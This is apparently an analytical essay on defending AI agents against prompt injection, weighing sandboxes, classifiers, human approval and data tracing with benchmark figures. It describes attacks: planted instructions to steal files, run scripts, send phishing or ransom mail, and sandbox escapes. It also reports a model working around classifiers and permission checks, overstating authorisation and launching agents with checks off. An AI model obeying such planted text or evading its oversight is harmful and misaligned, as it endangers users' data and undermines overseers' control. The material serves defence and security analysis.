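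Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports attack success rates by type of work. One test uses 1,804 attacks from public contests run by the security company Gray Swan. The attackers try to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing data or moving money, in 37 scenarios. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 0.3 percent chance of success in coding, 0.0 percent in tool use and 4.1 percent when the agent operated a computer through its screen. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall attack success rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24 and 53 percent.

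Anthropic tested browsing with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Fable 5.1 followed the planted text in 29 of the 1,100 attempts, or 2.6 percent, and in none when auto mode was on. The attackers had developed these texts against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well texts developed against Fable 5.1 would work.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks in the chat rarely succeeded in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often. An agent with a shell or a mailbox is exposed mainly to the second kind.

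Such figures also go out of date quickly. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts at Opus 5 succeeded 2.0 percent of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the figure for the same model was 4.8 percent, after Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios and begun to include requests that a safety classifier passes to an older model.

### When the attacker adapts

Most researchers test a defence with a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests are weak evidence of how a defence will hold up against an attacker who studies it and keeps trying. The team, which includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. In their main automated methods, a language model proposes planted texts, the researchers run them against the defended system, and the results guide the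 next proposals. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defences mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The table covers the other ten.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% success |
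| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
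| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded only 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1 percent against the first two defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

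These rates don't predict how often a planted post will work in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in the tests of classifiers, the classifier's confidence score. They still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. Willison doesn't share their hope that better testing will lead to reliable defences, and he thinks the results strengthen the case for Meta's Rule of Two.

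Anthropic's newer models show the same weakness. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and then gives it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan recently trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded with the models' reasoning turned on. Probes are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

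| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.7 | 90.9 | 18.2 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7 | 86.9 | 34.1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3 | 56.9 | 12.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 19.5 | 15.8 |

Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker practises on the same scenarios it later attacks. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may attract attention. But anyone can install a popular coding agent and practise on their own copy, so the test is still somewhat realistic.

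The figures for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, which receives any request that a classifier suspects involves hacking. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack was among them. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This safeguard against misuse therefore made the product easier to hijack, so anyone relying on a model's resistance needs to know which model will answer.

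### Code, files and phishing

CAISI, the US centre for AI standards at NIST, found a similar jump in attack success against an older model. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the benchmark's office tasks and tried them on other office tasks, where the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, although they had been developed only on office tasks.

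CAISI added three kinds of harm to AgentDojo. The planted text told the agent to download and run a program on a simulated user's computer, to steal data in bulk (such as by sending away all of the user's cloud files), or to send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed each kind of instruction.

CAISI compared five injected tasks, which had an average success rate of 57 percent. Attacks that told the agent to run a malicious script often succeeded. A longer task, in which the agent had to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete them and send a ransom demand, succeeded much less often. CAISI warns that the rarer attack still matters because it would do so much damage.

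The script is the worst of the five cases for a developer choosing what to protect, because it combines a high success rate with severe damage. An average that included harmless emails to strangers would hide this. The formula for expected loss therefore needs a separate *p* and *D* for each action the agent can take.

### A contest against 13 models

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises a larger test, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models in coding, tool use and computer use. Every model was hijacked at least once. The paper on the contest, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

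Attackers can easily meet a standard of one success when they make an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. CAISI also found that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, which supports choosing a model for its resistance. But more capable models weren't always more resistant, so developers can't assume that a general improvement in a model will bring the resistance OpenAI expects.

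Some attacks worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that worked on a resistant model were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse didn't hold. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses can therefore test attacks on a resistant one.

### Where the text appears

A model's resistance also depends on where it finds the planted text. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same text in 36 places, such as files, emails and web pages, and counted only the runs in which the agent read it. In coding tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions 2.6 times as often in a project's README or to-do file as in a code or data file.

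For some harmful tasks, how often the agent obeyed depended heavily on where the instruction appeared. It obeyed an instruction to make a secret list of the project's files 86 percent of the time when the instruction was in a README, 30 percent when it was in a data file and 19 percent when it was in a code file. It never obeyed an instruction in any of these places to delete a sensitive system file, but it deleted the file 67 percent of the time when the same instruction was in a tool's description. An attacker who writes an MCP server also writes its tool descriptions, and so can be far more dangerous than one who writes a web page.

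This fixed text succeeded at most 2.6 percent of the time against GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in each of the three types of work, but 67.0 percent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding. Guo and colleagues then trained a small model to write better attacks, using GPT-4o as the practice target. Its attacks succeeded in a third of 30 test cases against GPT-5.4, which it had not been trained against. Three standard attacks in the same places all failed.

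The study also complicates OpenAI's account of why attacks fail. In the tool-use tests, GPT-5.4 explicitly refused or flagged the planted text in 33 percent of failed attacks and ignored it in the other 67 percent. Ignoring the text protects the user just as well that time, but nobody learns that the page is hostile, and the attacker can try again.

### One percent, a hundred times

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

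P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent after 10 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300. At 0.1 percent per attempt, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63 percent. Sending that many planted emails automatically may cost very little.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The next table compares the formula's predictions with results for four Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's tests with the original Shade attacker.

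| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.7% | 200 | Over 99% | 67.5% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |

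The formula overestimates the danger in every row, mostly because an average combines easy and hard cases. If an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99, its average success rate is 1 percent, but repeating it gains the attacker nothing. CAISI saw a milder version of this when it tried each of its five injected tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent, whereas 25 independent attempts with a 57 percent chance each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

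An attacker who learns from each failure also has a better chance on the next attempt, as the stronger version of Shade demonstrates. But a company that notices the first attempts may block the rest.

An attacker can also send the same text to many people. Suppose 1,000 users have the same agent and each receives the same planted email. If such emails have an average success rate of 1 percent, each one will hijack ten agents on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the outcomes depend on a weakness that all the agents share, most emails will hijack none and an occasional one will hijack hundreds at once. A company may not survive several hundred losses in a day if it has insured itself against only ten small ones a year.

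### What a person can catch

Human approval is supposed to stop the attacks that the model doesn't resist. Meta's Rule of Two relies on it for agents that need all of the rule's three properties, and Safe Url prompts the user about addresses it doesn't recognise. But people can judge only what the approval request shows them, and they need different details for each type of action.

| Action | What the request should show | What the user may still miss |
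|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Every recipient, the final text and all attachments | Data in invisible characters or in an image's address |
| Running a command | The whole command and the folder it runs in | Files that the command will load |
| Opening a web address | The full address | The meaning of an encoded string |
| Deleting records | The records themselves | A false claim that made them look out of date |

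The approval request should also identify the page or message that led to the action. A user will probably stop a resignation letter addressed to the chief executive even without that information, but an unfamiliar address on an otherwise ordinary email looks much more suspicious if the user knows the address came from a stranger's post.

Approval requests take space to show and time to read. In the Flowsh experiment, the sandbox that allowed everything needed 6.7 approvals per completed task, so someone who gave such an agent ten tasks a day would have to answer 67 requests. If one request in 10,000 came from an attack, that person would see an attack about every five months, and always clicking "yes" would be right for the other 9,999 requests. People stop reading requests when the answer is nearly always the same, which is known as approval fatigue.

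The experiments on flow control don't show how much human approval would help in practice, because they didn't measure people's mistakes. Approval would reduce the expected loss as much as halving the model's attack success rate if people stopped half of all hijacked actions, but it wouldn't reduce the loss at all if they approved everything out of habit.

A person's judgement isn't independent of the model's either. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections look harmless, and that they often present the attacker's task as a step the agent must complete before it can do what the user asked. A user who reads the agent's request and explanation may find them just as convincing. The injections that get past the model are therefore likely to be harder for people to catch than the average injection.

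Approval also assumes the agent can't get around the check. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards), it found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. An attacker could exploit the same behaviour, so the host has to enforce approvals somewhere the agent can't change.

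### Classifiers in place of people

A classifier can review every action without getting tired. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) notes that Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with classifier review, became the default in mid-August 2026. Its first layer uses probes to check incoming data for planted instructions, and its second uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers.

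The best evidence for auto mode comes from the browser tests and from the commissioned test in which all 720 attempts failed. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4 percent would be unlikely, at 95 percent confidence. But if repeated attempts in the same scenario tend to fail together, the test is closer to 72 attempts, and the true rate could be as high as about 4 percent.

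Either limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, which did not include Rehberger's planted program file. Heaton doesn't consider the score of zero dishonest, but warns buyers that such a number usually supports a much narrower claim than they assume.

Adding a second layer also helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. If a model and a probe each miss 20 percent of attacks, 4 percent get past both only if their mistakes are unrelated. In the stronger coding test, the probes cut successful attacks on Opus 5 by four fifths, from 90.9 to 18.2 percent. For Sonnet 5, which resisted far more attacks on its own, the reduction was only a fifth, from 19.5 to 15.8 percent. A plausible explanation is that the texts subtle enough to mislead Sonnet 5 were also the hardest for the probes to detect.

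These coding figures cover only the probes, not the classifier that reviews tool calls, so auto mode as a whole may do better. It could also be combined with human approval, with a classifier handling routine calls and a person reviewing only rare, high-stakes ones, such as large payments or new software releases. That person would have fewer requests to read and more reason to read them.

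## Where the views part: which combinations warrant isolation

Classifiers and human approval let an agent both read untrusted text and hold dangerous tools, and try to block attacks before they reach those tools. Isolation prevents that combination with a limit that the host or operating system enforces regardless of the model's output. Supporters of all four views would isolate some agents, but they disagree about which ones because isolation also removes functions that people use.

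### What each form of isolation removes

| Form of isolation | What it removes | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Planted text from the context of later work | Influence anything the old session passes on, such as a summary or a saved note |
| File and network sandbox | Access to files and sites outside set limits | Alter the project's files, or leak data through a permitted site |
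| Machine without credentials | Keys and logins worth stealing | Misuse any service that a broker lets the agent reach |
| Browser without logins | Authority over the user's accounts | Distort the findings, or leak what the user typed in the request |
| Agent without outbound channels | Routes by which data can leave | Falsify answers or damage files |

A fresh session protects later work only if little text passes into it. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, applies this strictly to sorting bug reports. A program starts a new agent with no files, network access or rights, shows it the report and asks whether it describes a certain kind of fault. The program accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear" and treats any other reply as "unclear". The sorting agent sees only that word, so a planted report can at most be misfiled.

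*Twin Agent* (2026) lets more information through. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to another that can act. Allowing more hints makes the pair more useful but easier to attack, and the design has no security proof. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that if the main agent trusts a helper's report more than it would trust a raw web page, an attacker who controls the helper gains from the separation.

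Isolation can also slow an agent down. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites IsolateGPT, which puts each connected app in its own compartment and adds less than 30 percent overhead to most of the queries its developers tested. For browser agents, the survey describes a sandbox that checks web requests instead of clicks, because any change to a site requires a request.

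### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked users to approve almost every command and every file change. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue within weeks. In October 2025 the company added a sandbox for shell commands.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that limits both file changes and network access. Anthropic considers both limits necessary because an agent with open network access could send out the user's keys, and an agent that could change any file could free itself from the network limit. Commands can change files only inside the project folder. They have no direct network access, but a proxy outside the sandbox passes on requests to approved sites and asks the user about new ones. The operating system enforces the limits on each command and every program the command starts, which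 permission rules that cover only the tool call can't do.

In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, but it weakens the usual complaint that security gets in the way of work. The sandbox also puts a firmer limit on what a hijacked command can do.

According to Anthropic's product documentation, the sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments) still run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic therefore considers it insufficient for unattended work and recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the sandbox.

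Claude Cowork, which is for office workers, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic reasons that a developer can judge a shell command but most office workers can't, so their protection shouldn't depend on them approving commands. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The security software that companies use to monitor their computers also stays outside, and some customers objected that they could no longer see what was happening inside.

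### How sandboxes have failed

In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* described seven flaws that Pillar Security had found in Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In the typical case, a hijacked agent stays inside its sandbox and writes a file in the project folder, which it has permission to do. A trusted program outside the sandbox then reads the file and runs its contents. Other flaws involved lists of safe commands that did not account for the commands' arguments, or privileged background programs that the agent could reach from inside the sandbox. Cursor and OpenAI fixed flaws in their products. Google left its two Antigravity flaws unpatched because it considered them hard to exploit.

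Network limits have failed too. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox let a disguised address past the list of approved sites for about five months before Anthropic fixed it in March 2026. Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) describes a weakness in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. An agent could get an approved server to pass data to an attacker's server. The researchers knew of no real attack, and Vercel had no fix when they published in October.

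Anthropic found that the long-established components of its sandboxes held, while parts it had built itself failed. One of those parts was the proxy that let Claude Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The company now treats approving a site as granting access to every function the site offers. The repaired proxy accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token.

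An attacker generally still has to hijack the agent before exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, so even an imperfect sandbox makes the attack harder. A developer who used the sandbox to justify a weaker model would lose that benefit.

### Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI offers isolation as an optional setting. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode in February for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI extended the mode to personal accounts from June but still calls it unnecessary for most users.

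Lockdown Mode closes outbound channels. ChatGPT can read stored copies of web pages but not live ones, and it loses Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads. It may also stop showing images in ordinary answers. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that text planted in an uploaded file or a stored page can still reach the model and make an answer wrong. In Willison's terms, the mode removes the third part of the lethal trifecta, outbound communication, but leaves private data and untrusted content in place.

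Company administrators decide which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them against allowing any app they don't trust, or actions in trusted apps whose effects an outsider might see. It rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk, along with changes that only trusted people can see. These ratings apply to single actions, but unlike MCP's hints and OpenAI's older ratings, they depend on who can see the result. A comment on a public project would therefore be rated differently from a note in a private document.

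The mode has large gaps. Users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, the OpenAI product that relies most on a shell.

OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels warn users but don't block anything. Codex, for example, shows one beside the setting that gives the agent internet access, with an explanation of the risks. OpenAI plans to remove a label once its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. This plan reflects the fourth view, that improvements in measured resistance can eventually justify a capability that once needed a warning.

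### Untrusted text and a shell, without a sandbox

Anthropic has published two answers on whether it is acceptable to run an agent without isolation. In May 2026 it described auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". In its documentation from November, Anthropic requires isolation when a user turns off all permission checks, but treats it as an additional protection in auto mode.

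The case for running agents without isolation rests on tests such as one in which all 720 injection attempts against auto mode failed. Many developers also install strangers' packages every week without a sandbox, so an agent that does the same may seem to add little risk.

The evidence for sandboxing is stronger. Rehberger's planted program file got past auto mode in 80 percent of attempts, and it contained no instruction for the model to resist. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol think a single planted instruction could make any agent with an unrestricted shell leak data. Since a sandbox also reduces interruptions, a developer on a supported system has little reason to refuse one, except for jobs it breaks.

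A fair test would run auto mode with and without a sandbox on ordinary projects, where attackers can plant files as well as instructions. If the agents did no more damage without a sandbox than with one, the case for requiring it would be much weaker.

### Changes without private data

GitHub's design for agents in build pipelines supports Willison's objection to *Agents Rule of Two* that an agent can do harm without access to private data. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that a hijacked agent without secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues or add offensive links, so the design restricts what the agent can write as well as what it can read.

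The Cline incident shows how serious a change can be. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that user data was exposed, but thousands of people had downloaded the altered version of its program. Meta's rule would class the publishing system as sensitive, so the incident doesn't count against the rule, but a developer who asked only about private data would have missed the danger.

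The decision to isolate should depend on whether someone can undo the change an agent makes, and how many people it would affect first. One sandbox in the *Balkanization* survey groups an agent's actions into units that it can reverse, and in its developers' own tests every reversal succeeded. A damaged file in such a sandbox hardly warrants more isolation, but a software release or a message to a thousand customers does, because nobody can take it back. For the cases in between, limiting the number of changes usually takes less effort than isolation.

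Most published attacks on agents demonstrate data theft, which may reflect what researchers like to demonstrate. Incident records would show whether the rule needs a fourth condition if they counted harmful changes separately from leaks and included the cost of repairing each.

### A low attack success rate in place of isolation

A low attack success rate can be enough when the possible damage is small, as with the refund agent, although much of the protection there comes from its $50 limit. Isolation also has a drawback that attack success rates don't measure. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that an agent cut off from all outside content will ignore a genuine approval along with a forged one.

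The same paper gives reasons to distrust the alternative. Classifiers did about as well as guessing (scores of 0.43 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when attacks misrepresented the situation and avoided the usual injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 exposed a different weakness. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to refuse it.

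The exercise also poses a problem for data tracing. A host would label the user's prompt as trusted, so a policy that lets trusted instructions release private data would have allowed the transfer. A stricter policy on who may receive the credentials would have stopped it, as would a sandbox that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocked the outside address.

Sandboxes can't yet be compared directly with resistant models because they have no equivalent attack success rate. A sandbox can resist every attack for months, then fail every time once somebody finds a flaw. To compare the two, researchers would need to give the same adaptive attackers equal time against a resistant model and a sandboxed one, then measure the damage. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks can't justify removing a sandbox from an agent that holds production keys.

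### Sessions, calls and teams

Assessing the whole session is simpler, because a developer only needs to know which tools and data the agent has, but assessing each call lets the agent do more. The Flowsh experiment is some evidence for assessing each call, since Flowsh completed more tasks than a strict sandbox that stopped just as many attacks. That evidence is limited because researchers wrote the labels.

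Both units can be too small when several agents work together. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team that breaks the Rule of Two even though each agent obeys it. One agent reads strangers' emails, another reads private records, and both pass text to a third that can make payments.

To find such teams, the paper treats the agents as points on a map, with an arrow wherever one passes text to another. Let C be the set of agents that can change state or send data out. R(U) is the set that untrusted text can reach by following the arrows, and R(P) is the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if at least one agent belongs to all three sets:

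C ∩ R(U) ∩ R(P) ≠ ∅

In the paper's repaired team, the only parts of a sender's message that any model reads are fields that a program has extracted. This leaves R(U) empty, so the team passes however its other members are connected.

The same reasoning applies to sessions that share files or notes, and to Pillar's attacks, where the last step happens in an ordinary program outside the agent. A developer can start with the session but has to track any text that leaves it. Labelling each call is worth the extra effort when a session-wide restriction would block too much legitimate work. A trial in which ordinary staff wrote the labels would show how often this is the case.

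### Four agents under the four views

The table gives the verdict that each view suggests for four common agents.

| Agent | Class each tool | Restrict the combination | Trace the data | Rely on resistance and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a public repository | Ask before each shell command | Take away keys and private files, or the network | Monitor commands in a sandbox and ask when labels conflict | Let a classifier review commands on the developer's machine |
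| Email assistant | Let it write drafts only | Let it write drafts or use fixed recipients | Send replies that the labels permit | Send routine replies and ask about risky ones |
| Web research agent | Let it browse freely | Take away logins and private files | Keep private files but block requests that reveal them | Keep logins and ask before purchases or posts |
| Pipeline bot that reads strangers' reports | Forbid the shell | Take away access to anything sensitive | Let a separate reader return one of a few fixed answers | Isolate it, because nobody is there to approve |

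**The coding agent** reads issues, documentation and packages that strangers wrote, and runs commands on a laptop that holds keys. Asking the developer to approve every command leads back to approval fatigue. Data tracing needs a sandbox because the host has to observe what each command reads. Only the fourth view leaves the agent on the developer's machine without isolation, and the evidence for doing so is weak. A sandbox without production keys is the better default. The developer should also check any settings or scripts the agent has changed before opening the project in other programs.

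Anthropic's Claude Code on the web is an example of how such an agent can still publish its work. It runs in a sandbox with a limited credential, while a proxy outside the sandbox holds the real GitHub token. The proxy checks, among other things, that the agent is changing only the branch (a separate line of work in the project) that the user chose.

The email assistant is harder to isolate because its mailbox alone supplies the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out). A fresh session doesn't help much when the reply depends on what a stranger wrote. Two of the views would limit the assistant to writing drafts, one because sending is irreversible and the other because the assistant has all three dangerous properties.

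When a client emails to ask for a delivery date, the three approaches handle the reply differently. With a draft-only assistant, the user has to send it. Data tracing lets an ordinary reply go out automatically but blocks one to which a prompt injection has added a salary file. Relying on the model also lets replies go out automatically, but the user learns about the salary file only if the model or a classifier catches it. Drafts are probably best for a person who answers ten emails a day, while a company that answers thousands has more reason to set up data tracing.

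**The web research agent** doesn't need logins for most research, and removing them satisfies the combination view without any approvals. But removing logins doesn't protect secrets in the request itself. If a company asks the agent to investigate a rival it secretly plans to buy, the agent's searches could reveal the plan. Data tracing could block those searches, but it would also block much of the research. For users with such secrets, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode disables Deep Research entirely, which is stricter than any verdict in the table.

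There is most agreement about isolating the pipeline bot. Anyone on the internet can write to it, attackers lose nothing by trying again, and nobody is watching. Even someone who trusts models to resist injection would have no other safeguard here.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows are one example of isolation. The agent runs in a container behind a firewall, and separate programs hold the keys for the model and the MCP servers. The agent can read from GitHub, but it can only propose changes, which ordinary code checks after the agent has finished. This code limits the kinds and number of changes (for example, to three pull requests per run) and can remove secrets and web addresses from the text.

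The design did not prevent GitLost, a leak that Noma disclosed in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an attacker without an account on the victim's systems could extract private code by posting one issue in a public repository. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) stresses that the workflow was misconfigured. The agent could read a private repository and publish text publicly, so the attacker did not need its keys. Four months before the disclosure, GitHub had announced plans for rules that distinguish public from private repositories, the kind of control this case required.

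### A procedure for deciding

A developer can combine the useful parts of the four views in five steps:

1. List the sources. Include saved notes, tool descriptions and messages from other agents, as well as web pages and email.
2. List the sinks and the worst outcome of each. Include any file that another program will later run.
3. Find the paths between them. Within a session, assume that every source can reach every sink. Then look for paths through shared files, caches and other agents.
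4. Remove the cheapest link in each dangerous path, such as an unused key, a tool the job doesn't need or the freedom to choose any recipient.
5. Isolate the agent where no link can go without ruining the job. Move the reading to a session with no power to act, or move the whole job to a machine with nothing valuable on it.

The procedure assumes that planted text can take full control of the model, that the lists are complete, and that the host enforces each restriction where the agent can't change it. The first assumption is pessimistic for a resistant model, but with it the developer doesn't have to guess how resistant the model will be next month. Incomplete lists are the bigger problem, since Cline's developers would have needed to notice the shared cache to list it.

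For a bot like Cline's, the source is an issue that anyone can write. The shell is the worst sink, because an attacker can use it to publish a false release through the cache. The bot doesn't need a shell to sort reports, so removing it is the easiest fix. The bot can still post comments, but the worst outcome there is spam, and a limit of one comment per issue would prevent most of it. With the shell removed and comments limited, this bot needs no further isolation unless it can also read something private.

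Some paths remain after step 5. An assistant that must read strangers' email, consult private files and answer within seconds can't drop any of these requirements, so its owner has to choose between data tracing, human approval and accepting the loss.

### Weighing the loss against the lost function

The formula for expected loss can show whether isolation is worth its cost. If isolation prevents a share *r* of the loss and costs *C* a year in lost function, it pays when:

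r × n × p × (1 − a) × D > C

The table explains the other symbols, which come from the earlier formula. All its figures are invented.

| | Coding agents for 20 developers | One web research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planted texts read in a year (*n*) | 200 | 1,000 |
| Attack success rate (*p*) | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Share that a person stops (*a*) | 0 | 0 |
| Damage per successful attack (*D*) | $300,000 | $2,000 |
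| Expected loss in a year | $300,000 | $2,000 |
| Share that isolation prevents (*r*) | 90% | 90% |
| Loss avoided | $270,000 | $1,800 |
| Cost in lost function (*C*) | $40,000 | $5,000 |

The developers should use a sandbox, even if blocked connections take 20 hours of each developer's time a year, valued at $100 an hour. The research agent should keep its login to a paid news archive, because removing it would cost more than the attacks do.

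If the other figures stay the same, the sandbox costs more than it saves once the attack success rate falls below about 0.07 percent. Anthropic reports a rate of about 0.1 percent for single attempts against Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's benchmark. At that rate, the sandbox would still save $54,000 and cost $40,000, but a slightly better model could reverse the decision.

That calculation is only as reliable as its estimates of *p* and the damage. The value of *p* can jump when the attacker improves, as it did for Opus 5 in the stronger coding test. If a stolen key could cost $3 million instead of $300,000, the sandbox would be worthwhile unless the attack success rate fell below 0.007 percent. A company that couldn't survive one such loss should isolate its agents at even lower rates.
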